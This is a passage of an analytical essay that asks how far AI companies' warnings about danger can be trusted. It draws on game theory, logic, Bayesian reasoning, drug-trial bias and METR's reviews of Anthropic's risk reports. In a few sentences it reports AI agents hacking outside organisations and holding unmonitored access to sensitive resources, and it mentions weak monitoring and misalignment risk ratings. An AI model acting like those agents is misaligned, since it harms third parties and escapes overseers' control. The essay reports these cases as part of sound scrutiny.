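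This is a strong objection to a long pause, but a much weaker one to research and testing that can be done during development, like the $10 billion programme in the example. It also doesn't justify a company moving fast only because its rivals do, since the company's gain from finishing first is mostly another company's loss.

### Why a company might ask for rules

Suppose the chief executive in the example would accept a $7.5 billion loss for the public's sake but would not let a less careful rival take over the market. The company won't spend the money alone, but it could still sincerely support a law that made every company spend it. The same reasoning could apply to a coordinated slowdown.

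Even a company that cares only about profit may want a rule that binds it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a game between two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose model and makes it safe to some degree. A specialist then adapts the model for a use such as medical screening and can make it safer. Safer products earn more, the companies share the revenue, and each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

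Before the game starts, a regulator may set a minimum level of safety for either company or both. The table uses numbers from the paper and assumes that the companies split the revenue equally.

| Rule | Safety when the developer finishes | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
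| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A weak rule that applies only to the specialist can make the final product slightly less safe than it would be with no rule, because the developer can stop spending on safety and leave the work to the specialist, who is legally required to do it. The developer's profit rises, while the specialist's almost disappears. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split of the revenue that gives each company a part, some weak rule has this effect.

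When the regulator sets high enough minimums for both, the product becomes safer and both companies earn more. They could not achieve this with a promise alone, because once the developer has invested, the specialist earns more by doing less than it agreed to, and the developer knows this in advance. A law makes the promise credible, so both companies would be willing to pay for it. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation.

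The game gives reason to suspect a developer that wants rules only for the companies that use its models. A developer that asks for strict rules on itself as well is harder to accuse of shifting the burden. But the game leaves out harm to strangers, and because it has only one developer, it can't show whether a rule would keep out new developers.

The same request for regulation could give a company an advantage by keeping out new developers, since fixed costs weigh most on small companies. A law can also require safeguards that an established company already has, leaving it with little to change while its rivals have to build them. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance costs, which would help if lawmakers set the threshold well. But a small developer with a dangerous model can cause as much damage as a large one, and it has less of its own to lose.

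In the worked example, the law would cost the company $7.5 billion more than it saved. If driving out rivals earned the company $8 billion, it would lobby for the law out of self-interest alone. Society could still gain overall if the loss of competition did less than $15 billion of harm.

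## When a speaker's motive bears on a claim

A law that enriches a company can still benefit the public, but people first have to decide whether to believe what the company says about the danger. Many critics think the motive settles that. Spelled out, their argument goes like this:

1. AI companies gain if people believe that AI is dangerous.
2. People who gain from a belief tend to promote it whether or not it is true.
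3. AI companies say that AI is dangerous.
4. So the claim that AI is dangerous is false, or at least unsupported.

If AI companies would have warned of danger whether or not it was real, their word alone gives little reason to believe in it. Their warning isn't evidence against the danger either. An umbrella seller who predicts rain every morning is still right on the days when it rains. Nor is the claim unsupported, unless the companies' word is the only evidence anyone has. Even the conclusion that their word counts for little depends on the argument's premises being true, including the premise about who issues the warnings.

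METR (2026) distinguished unsupported claims from false ones in its May review of Anthropic's claim that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

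### Fallacies and fair suspicions

The *genetic fallacy* is judging a claim true or false solely by where it came from. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel discussed it in their textbook *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method* (1934). The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. The daydream is no reason to accept or reject the ring structure. Chemists accept it because of how benzene behaves.

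The origin of a belief does matter when it supplies the only reason to hold that belief. Someone who says it is 20 degrees outside because a thermometer says so, and then finds that the thermometer is broken, may still be right but no longer has any grounds for the claim.

A *circumstantial ad hominem* attacks an argument by pointing to the arguer's interests or situation. Logic textbooks often list it as a fallacy, but the philosopher Douglas Walton argued in *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998) that such attacks can be reasonable. He reserved "circumstantial" for the charge that people's conduct contradicts what they say, and treated the charge of self-interest as a separate type. In a reasonable charge of self-interest, the critic concludes only that the argument deserves less credit than it would without the arguer's bias.

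In one of Walton's examples, Wilma argues that reports about acid rain are exaggerated and that action would cost too much. Bob points out that she has a senior position at a coal company. Her job gives listeners good reason to ask whether she has left out evidence for the other side, particularly if she had seemed neutral, but it doesn't show that the reports are accurate.

Walton also thought that whether one-sidedness is a fault depends on the kind of conversation. Nobody expects a defence lawyer to make the prosecution's case, but someone who claims to be weighing the evidence should consider both sides. A chief executive's essay on AI risk is partly advocacy and partly an assessment of evidence, so readers can reasonably disagree about which standard to apply. Under either standard, anyone who alleges bias should have evidence of it, since many people with a stake in a question still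 answer it honestly.

A critic who treats a company's warnings as marketing and its sacrifices as public relations has a theory that no behaviour could contradict, so the company's behaviour can't count as evidence for it. In October 2026 Amodei replied to a critic, Nathan Calvin, with a list of safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict filters on biological questions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei conceded someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each measure. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial.

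### What listeners can check for themselves

Motive matters least when an argument rests on premises that anyone can check. For example, a cryptographer can run Anthropic's attack on the HAWK signature scheme without trusting the company, and anyone can redo the arithmetic of an argument about externalities. An author's interests may suggest where to look for mistakes, such as in the assumptions that suit the author best, but the reader still has to find one.

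*Testimony* is a statement that hearers must take partly on trust because they can't check its basis. In the reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. Outsiders can't read customers' conversations to confirm this, so it matters a good deal whether Anthropic would say it if it weren't true.

A company can also mislead people with true statements by choosing which ones to publish. Checking each statement won't reveal what the company left out.

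Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its assessment of misalignment with eight numbered claims. A logician could check whether those claims, if true, would justify the conclusion. But some of the case rests on Anthropic's experience with its earlier models, which outsiders can only partly verify, and Anthropic chose what to include in the public version.

### How much an interested speaker's word is worth

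Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a way to calculate how far testimony should change a listener's mind. It uses the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

*odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)*

A hypothetical listener thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that some danger is real. The table shows what the listener should believe after hearing from each of three speakers. The probabilities are invented.

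| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains by warning | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 22% | 11% |
| Neutral | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 64% | 8% |
| Loses by warning | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 83% | 13% |

In 100 such cases, the danger is real in 20. The speaker who gains by warning warns in 18 of those, but also in 64 of the other 80, so only 18 of the 82 warnings (22%) are correct. The speaker who loses by warning almost never raises a false alarm, so a warning from that speaker is much stronger evidence of danger. That speaker's silence isn't very reassuring, though, because they usually keep quiet even when the danger is real.

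The self-interested warning barely raises the listener's estimate, but it doesn't push it below 20%, because self-interest weakens the testimony without making the danger less likely. People may feel that it does make the danger less likely because they often learn of a motive after they have heard the warning. A listener who thought the speaker was neutral would have raised the estimate to 64%, and should lower it to 22% on discovering the interest. The danger then seems much less likely than before, but only because the listener had given the warning too much weight.

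A warning is evidence against a danger only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger is not real. A critic could argue that this is true of AI companies, because a company with a dangerous product might hide the danger for fear of lawsuits, while one with a harmless product might boast about how dangerous it is. If a company would warn with probability 0.3 when its product is dangerous and 0.6 when it is harmless, a listener who hears a warning should lower their estimate of the probability of danger from 20% to 11%.

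This argument is coherent, and it is the best way to argue from the companies' motives that their warnings are false. But it requires evidence that companies both conceal real dangers and invent others. OpenAI took almost 12 weeks to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach, which is some evidence of concealment but, since the breach was real, not of invention.

### What funding does to drug trials

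Medical researchers have measured how much a financial interest affects published findings. The largest comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical research. It drew on 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the finding was more common in industry-funded studies.

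| Finding | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| The overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| The results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| The conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Blinding was adequate | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

If half of independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64% of industry-funded studies would. This difference is real but much smaller than the difference between the invented neutral and self-interested speakers. A reader who ignored every industry-funded trial would lose a lot of good evidence. The figure for harms is too uncertain to show a difference in either direction.

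Ordinary checks of quality don't explain the gap. Industry-funded studies were, if anything, better at *blinding*, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. The bias may enter when a company chooses a weak competitor for comparison or decides what to publish. Part of the gap may be innocent, since companies have reason to fund trials of drugs that already look promising. Because results and conclusions agreed less in industry-funded studies, a simple precaution is to read the results and give less weight to the authors' summary.

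In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared 74 trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with what journals published about them. The agency judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 others, 22 were never published, 11 were published with a positive slant and three were published as negative. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the agency judged only 51% positive.

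When Turner and colleagues combined all the agency's data, the antidepressants still beat a placebo, though selective publication had made their average effect look about a third larger than it was. Similarly, a critic who showed that a company had chosen its evidence selectively would have shown that the evidence overstated the company's case, but perhaps not that the case was wrong.

Selection can be more damaging with safety tests. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each test. If its developer picks three tests in advance and publishes the results, the model has a 12.5% chance of passing all three. If the developer runs ten tests and publishes three passes, it has about a 95% chance of having three to publish. A much safer model, which passes each test 95% of the time, would pass three chosen in advance about 86% of the time and would almost certainly pass at least three of ten.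 Three published passes therefore favour the safer model by a likelihood ratio of nearly 7 if the developer chose the tests beforehand, but only about 1.06 if it chose them afterwards.

The published sentence, "the model passed these three tests", would be true in both cases, so readers need to know how many other tests there were. Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials only because the drug companies had registered them with a regulator.

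### Choosing between experts

Most people can't check a cryptographic proof or an evaluation of an AI model, so even a public argument works partly as testimony for them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman listed five sources of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
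- whether other experts agree
- what others who can judge expertise think of them, as shown by credentials, for example
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past record

Interests are thus one of five considerations. Goldman argues that a novice with nothing else to go on should trust an unbiased expert more than one with a clear bias. He cites a study of economic analyses of cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Such a distortion doesn't require anyone to lie, because interests can also shape sincere opinions.

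Goldman also notes that both experts often have interests that reduce their credibility, as both sides of the AI dispute do. Comparing their motives then won't help much, and the novice has to rely on the other four sources.

The number of experts on each side can also mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says, so hearing from a thousand followers adds nothing to hearing from the guru. In the invented Bayesian example, ten speakers who each gain by warning would raise the listener's estimate to 45% if they reached their views independently, but it would stay at 22% if they only repeated the first speaker. A bias shared by a whole field is harder for a novice to detect, because the people best able to point it out may share it. This worry is fair for AI safety researchers, many of whom know each other and depend on the same few funders, and equally fair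 for engineers who are paid to build AI quickly.

### Statements against interest

The law can treat a statement as more credible when it harms the speaker. American federal courts normally exclude *hearsay*, a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception when the speaker is unavailable and the statement was so contrary to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The interest can be financial, or it can be avoiding a lawsuit or prosecution. In criminal cases, a statement that exposes the speaker to criminal liability also needs other evidence of its trustworthiness.

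The Supreme Court limited this exception in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris, who admitted transporting it but said it belonged to Fredel Williamson. Harris then refused to testify. The Court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker. A suspect may mix true admissions with false claims, and blaming someone else can serve the suspect's interest.

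Anthropic's August report contains some statements of this kind. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a gap in a *classifier*, a program that screens conversations for dangerous content, had gone unnoticed for 11 months. The gap led the company to revise an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz lists further admissions in *Anthropic Risk Report*, such as agents having unrestricted and unmonitored access to sensitive resources in one case.

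These admissions could drive customers away from Anthropic or invite regulation, so they are probably true. Under the reasoning in *Williamson*, however, they lend little support to the reassuring parts of the same report. An organisation that admits to a classifier gap gains a reputation for candour, which makes readers more inclined to believe its overall rating of "low". Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for the disclosures but has to presume that it isn't leaving out the worst problems.

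### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A company reporting on the danger of its own products usually has some interest in finding little, since a high rating might delay a release or alarm a regulator. Calvin's criticism cited a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. When a company assesses its own products, its reassurances therefore deserve the suspicion usually directed at warnings.

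METR published two reviews of the August report. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October and examined only the internal version of the report, which contained material that the public version left out. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR says Anthropic's comments led to minor changes but not to different conclusions.

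Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The public version gave too favourable an impression of monitoring, much as the medical journals did of antidepressants. Anthropic may have had a good reason, since a detailed account of gaps in monitoring could help someone exploit them, but the effect on readers is the same. METR's agreement about the overall risk should count for more than Anthropic's own rating, because METR had less to gain from it. But METR relied on a document Anthropic had written and did not investigate for itself, so it could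 have missed whatever Anthropic missed.

METR had much more access for its November work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data, including benchmark scores and computing use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

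Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. Readers can examine some of the evidence. In METR's main analysis, scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers have to trust METR about most of the rest, including its estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of possible bottlenecks.

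METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the second of the two reviews, came out the same day. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This second review also exposed a clear case of selective reporting. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

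Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. The statement was still misleading because it left out how close the estimate was and how uncertain Anthropic was about it, which made progress look slower and the situation less urgent. A company that exaggerated the power of its AI at every opportunity would have rounded 1.97 up.

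Anthropic said that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, gave the same reason and called the details commercially sensitive, but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Withholding such details helps Anthropic's business, and it also helps safety if a faster race is more dangerous. Anthropic would probably have redacted them whether the hidden evidence was alarming or reassuring, so readers can infer little about that evidence from the redactions. They do limit how confident outsiders can be, and METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

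METR disclosed some of its interests. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. That gives it a reason to soften its criticism, which makes the criticisms it does make of Anthropic somewhat more credible and its reassurances somewhat less so. But an organisation that studies dangerous AI also attracts more attention when it finds rapid progress. Sacks and others dispute METR's independence more broadly.

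The finding spread well beyond the people who could judge it. AP (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing AI "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI, less than a year away, with no clear bottlenecks to stop it. But METR could not publish details of the bottlenecks, so readers can't test the part of the evidence on which that forecast most depends.

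METR's testimony is more useful than an ordinary company report because METR had the right to tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. Readers therefore know roughly where material was withheld, but this right doesn't help with evidence that nobody collected. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion by then, so there was no unwelcome finding to suppress, but readers can't use the check to test what Anthropic says about its priorities.

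## Claims that AI warnings serve the companies, and the evidence

A company's warning about AI is weaker evidence of danger if the company would gain from giving it even without any danger. Critics have suggested that a warning can advertise how powerful the product is, distract people from the harm AI does now, or help bring about rules that keep out rivals. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024; first posted in 2023) lists all three of these gains.

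They were writing about a quarrel between researchers who study present harms, such as bias, and those who worry about extinction. They said that companies benefit from talk of extinction, not that companies invented it. On their account, a professor with no stake in AI can serve corporate interests by accident. The accusation that companies warn in order to benefit goes further, so it requires evidence of what their leaders believed and intended.

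### Warnings as advertising

Warnings of extinction can advertise a company's product, because an AI system capable of wiping out humanity could presumably also do routine office work. Bristow and colleagues add that such warnings make the work sound important to recruits and encourage investors who want a share in something extremely powerful. The timing of the 2026 warnings fits this claim. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI presented themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed capital before listing their shares. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reported that Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in the largest share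 offering ever.

The claim that AI warnings serve the companies issuing them can be true even if no one is lying. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a core advantage. A company that profits from a fear in this way has little reason to examine it critically.

If warnings were mainly advertising, the companies with the most AI to sell should warn the loudest. Warnings should also increase when a company is raising money, and executives should sound more worried in public than in private.

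In December 2024 The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, collected statements about AI by the heads of the biggest technology companies. Elon Musk was the only current head who had explicitly said that AI threatened humanity's existence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had compared AI to a microwave oven, while his company's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years. So companies could sell a great deal of AI without warning that it was dangerous. But Nvidia and Meta already had large profits, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders had both warned of extinction, needed investors to believe in products that did not yet exist.

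The public statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, are a closer test. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023 he was saying he didn't think everyone would go extinct. His September 2024 essay on AI's future did not mention extinction, and OpenAI raised $6.6 billion the next month. Altman was playing down the danger while courting investors, the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts.

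A reader of the newsletter suggested another explanation, that Altman used fear to win support for OpenAI as a safety project, then dropped the subject once safety got in the way of profit. The journalist largely agreed that this was possible, but guessed that Altman had been sincere in 2015. Altman began warning again in 2026. An approaching share listing gave him a new reason to advertise, but he also had new cause for concern because OpenAI's agents had by then broken into other organisations' systems.

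The best-known witness to what executives say in private is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces posts in which Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt," and said that many executives soften their language for the press. Outsiders can't check what he heard, but he had just left Anthropic over the danger and had little reason to protect its reputation.

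Advertising therefore seems a poor explanation of why these leaders became worried, though it better explains why a company might publicise the worry at a convenient time.

### Warnings as a distraction

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), a journalist at the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, compares the AI industry with the tobacco industry. Kayser-Bril recounts how cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by drawing attention to future catastrophe rather than casting doubt on present harm.

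Much of the argument rests on events in 2023. In March, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were concerned with discrimination and deepfakes. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's warning about extinction and praised voluntary American rules. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

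This version of the accusation doesn't require a conspiracy, and Kayser-Bril thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than agreed on it in secret. Others have made similar complaints. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, says the choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the renewed talk of extinction pushed aside existing risks, such as military systems already used to kill people.

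But the order of events in 2023 doesn't show that the earlier ones caused the later ones. Von der Leyen may have wanted a lighter law to help European companies compete, whatever she thought about extinction. The final Act also still addresses present-day problems, banning social scoring and setting rules for AI used in hiring.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the accusation as the *Distraction Argument*. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and its second is that these effects distract people from the harm AI causes now. The table gives their reply on each effect.

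| Alleged effect of talk about extinction | Reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Spending on generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the worry |
| Executives dominate policy debates and advocate self-regulation | Executives have long done this in other industries, usually by playing risks down |
| Companies turn discussion towards future risks | There is little evidence of this, and companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands |
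| Political leaders concentrate on future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

They also reject the second premise, because the amount of attention isn't always fixed. Worry about extinction can lead people to ask what else might go wrong with AI. They cite evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased. They concede that some distraction is possible, for instance when one group wants to remove biased material from training data and another thinks this does nothing to prevent catastrophe.

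Their reply is good on causes but weaker on what would have happened otherwise. For example, if interest in AI ethics grew by 10%, it might have grown by 30% had nobody mentioned extinction. The California example is also out of date, because the governor who vetoed the 2024 bill signed a law on frontier models a year later.

An experiment can address the problem of comparison by showing different people different messages. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various risks concerned them.

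The headlines about catastrophe raised people's concern about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms. In every group, people worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the accusation, that fear of catastrophe makes the public forget about bias and misinformation.

The experiments don't test other versions of the distraction claim. Survey participants can easily worry about two things at once, but a legislature with time to pass one AI bill or a foundation with one grant to give has to choose. Studying people who have read a few headlines also can't show how years of coverage affect a newspaper's priorities. Researchers could test these versions by comparing committee hearings, grants and enforcement cases before and after waves of publicity about extinction. The shortage of technical papers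 on dependence and lost skills is consistent with distraction in research, though companies' influence over what academics study could also explain it.

The experiments also can't show why anyone issued a warning. An executive might try to distract the public and fail, or distract legislators without meaning to.

### Warnings as a way to exclude rivals

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem," as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

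The dispute seems to have grown out of Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to be more open about their work and protects whistleblowers. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic would have preferred one federal standard but backed the state law because Congress had made no progress. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine. He argued that simple rules with thresholds that protect startups would help the whole industry and prevent the kind of heavy regulation that nuclear power received.

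Others share Sacks's suspicion. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames fear of superintelligence for decisions that leave the industry less transparent and more consolidated. The accusation is most plausible when a company asks for a rule that it already satisfies and its smaller competitors don't. The leaders of such a company could believe their warnings and still favour the remedies that suit them.

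If Anthropic's warnings were meant to serve the company, we would expect the rules it supports to burden small developers more than large ones, and other leading companies to welcome regulation too. But most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic was also the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, and OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it". A year earlier, Google, OpenAI and Meta had all fought SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The Obsolete Newsletter takes this as a sign that most of the industry doesn't want regulation, whatever its leaders say.

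A supporter of Sacks could answer that one company can gain from a rule that its competitors dislike. Anthropic sells itself as the careful developer, so any law that rewards care may help it against OpenAI as well as startups. That is true, but the effect on startups would then be mostly incidental, and Sacks's complaint was about startups.

Other critics accuse Anthropic of nearly the opposite. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, calls Amodei's September proposals "relatively toothless". The Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic has lobbied to weaken safety bills. A weak rule can't easily drive out competitors, though legislators might see it as a reason not to pass a stronger one. Both accusations could be true if Anthropic wants a particular kind of regulation. In 2024, for instance, it asked California's legislators to narrow SB 1047, and after they did, it wrote that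 the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company might do this to gain an advantage or to get a law it considers workable. To tell which, someone would have to examine how the changes Anthropic asked for would have affected safety and its competitors.

### Scott Alexander's reply

The most forceful reply to all three accusations is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, which the blogger Scott Alexander published on 15 October 2026. Alexander (2026) calls them "clearly false" for three reasons: experts outside the companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

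#### What unaffiliated researchers think

Alexander's main evidence about experts is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. He says most of them were academics who did not work for companies. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and 72% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

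These estimates cover more than extinction, because someone who expects people to survive but lose all influence over their future would also count as worried. In the previous round, in 2023, the share of researchers who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question's wording. For the version closest to the one Alexander quotes, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

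Most of the researchers the survey team contacts do not reply. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, reached 18,459 working email addresses in October 2023 and got 2,778 responses, or 15%. If 250 of every 1,000 researchers were worried, and 30% of them responded but only 10% of the others did, the survey would get responses from 75 worried researchers and 75 others. The response rate would be 15%, and half of the respondents would be worried, compared with a quarter of the field.

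Nobody knows whether worried researchers are three times as likely to respond. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead author says that the team worked hard to limit this kind of bias and that a larger survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 4%. But self-selection can have large effects. When the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a similar question beforehand, the median was about 50%, ten times the median among researchers. The event's organisers attribute the difference largely to who chose to attend, though the audience also answered more than two years after the researchers did.

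Even if the true figure were a quarter, that would be far too many academics for a corporate plot to explain. But Alexander also says that unaffiliated experts are "just as concerned" as company staff. To show that, he would need the same figures for researchers inside the companies, and he doesn't give them.

Academics have a partly selfish interest too, since excitement about AI brings them students, grants and job offers. That would give them a reason to exaggerate AI's power, but less reason to want AI stopped. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

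Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning and began warning the public about AI in 2023. He writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That is true of Bengio, but Hinton worked for Google until he resigned in 2023. His case is better evidence of someone giving up a position in the industry than of an outsider's opinion. The third winner, Yann LeCun, says he isn't worried, and Alexander notes that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

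#### What the leaders said before they had companies

In October 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded, Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. That month he took part in a long conversation about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with superintelligence. MIRI published an edited and paraphrased 62-page transcript. The transcript is good evidence that Amodei took the subject seriously when he had no commercial stake in it. It is weaker evidence for Alexander's claim that company leaders gave "the exact same warnings" then as now, because the conversation was about one nonprofit's plans and did not amount to a call to slow the AI industry, which barely existed.

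Amodei's record from 2017 is a closer match. He was working on safety at OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit. In a podcast interview that Alexander quotes, he asked how to get AI organisations to cooperate on safety as more of them joined the field. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. According to The New Yorker, Hedley suggested that OpenAI might avert an arms race by building a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

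Amodei's 2026 essays develop an idea he was pursuing nine years earlier, when a coalition would have slowed his own employer. This is hard to explain if Anthropic made up the danger to sell shares.

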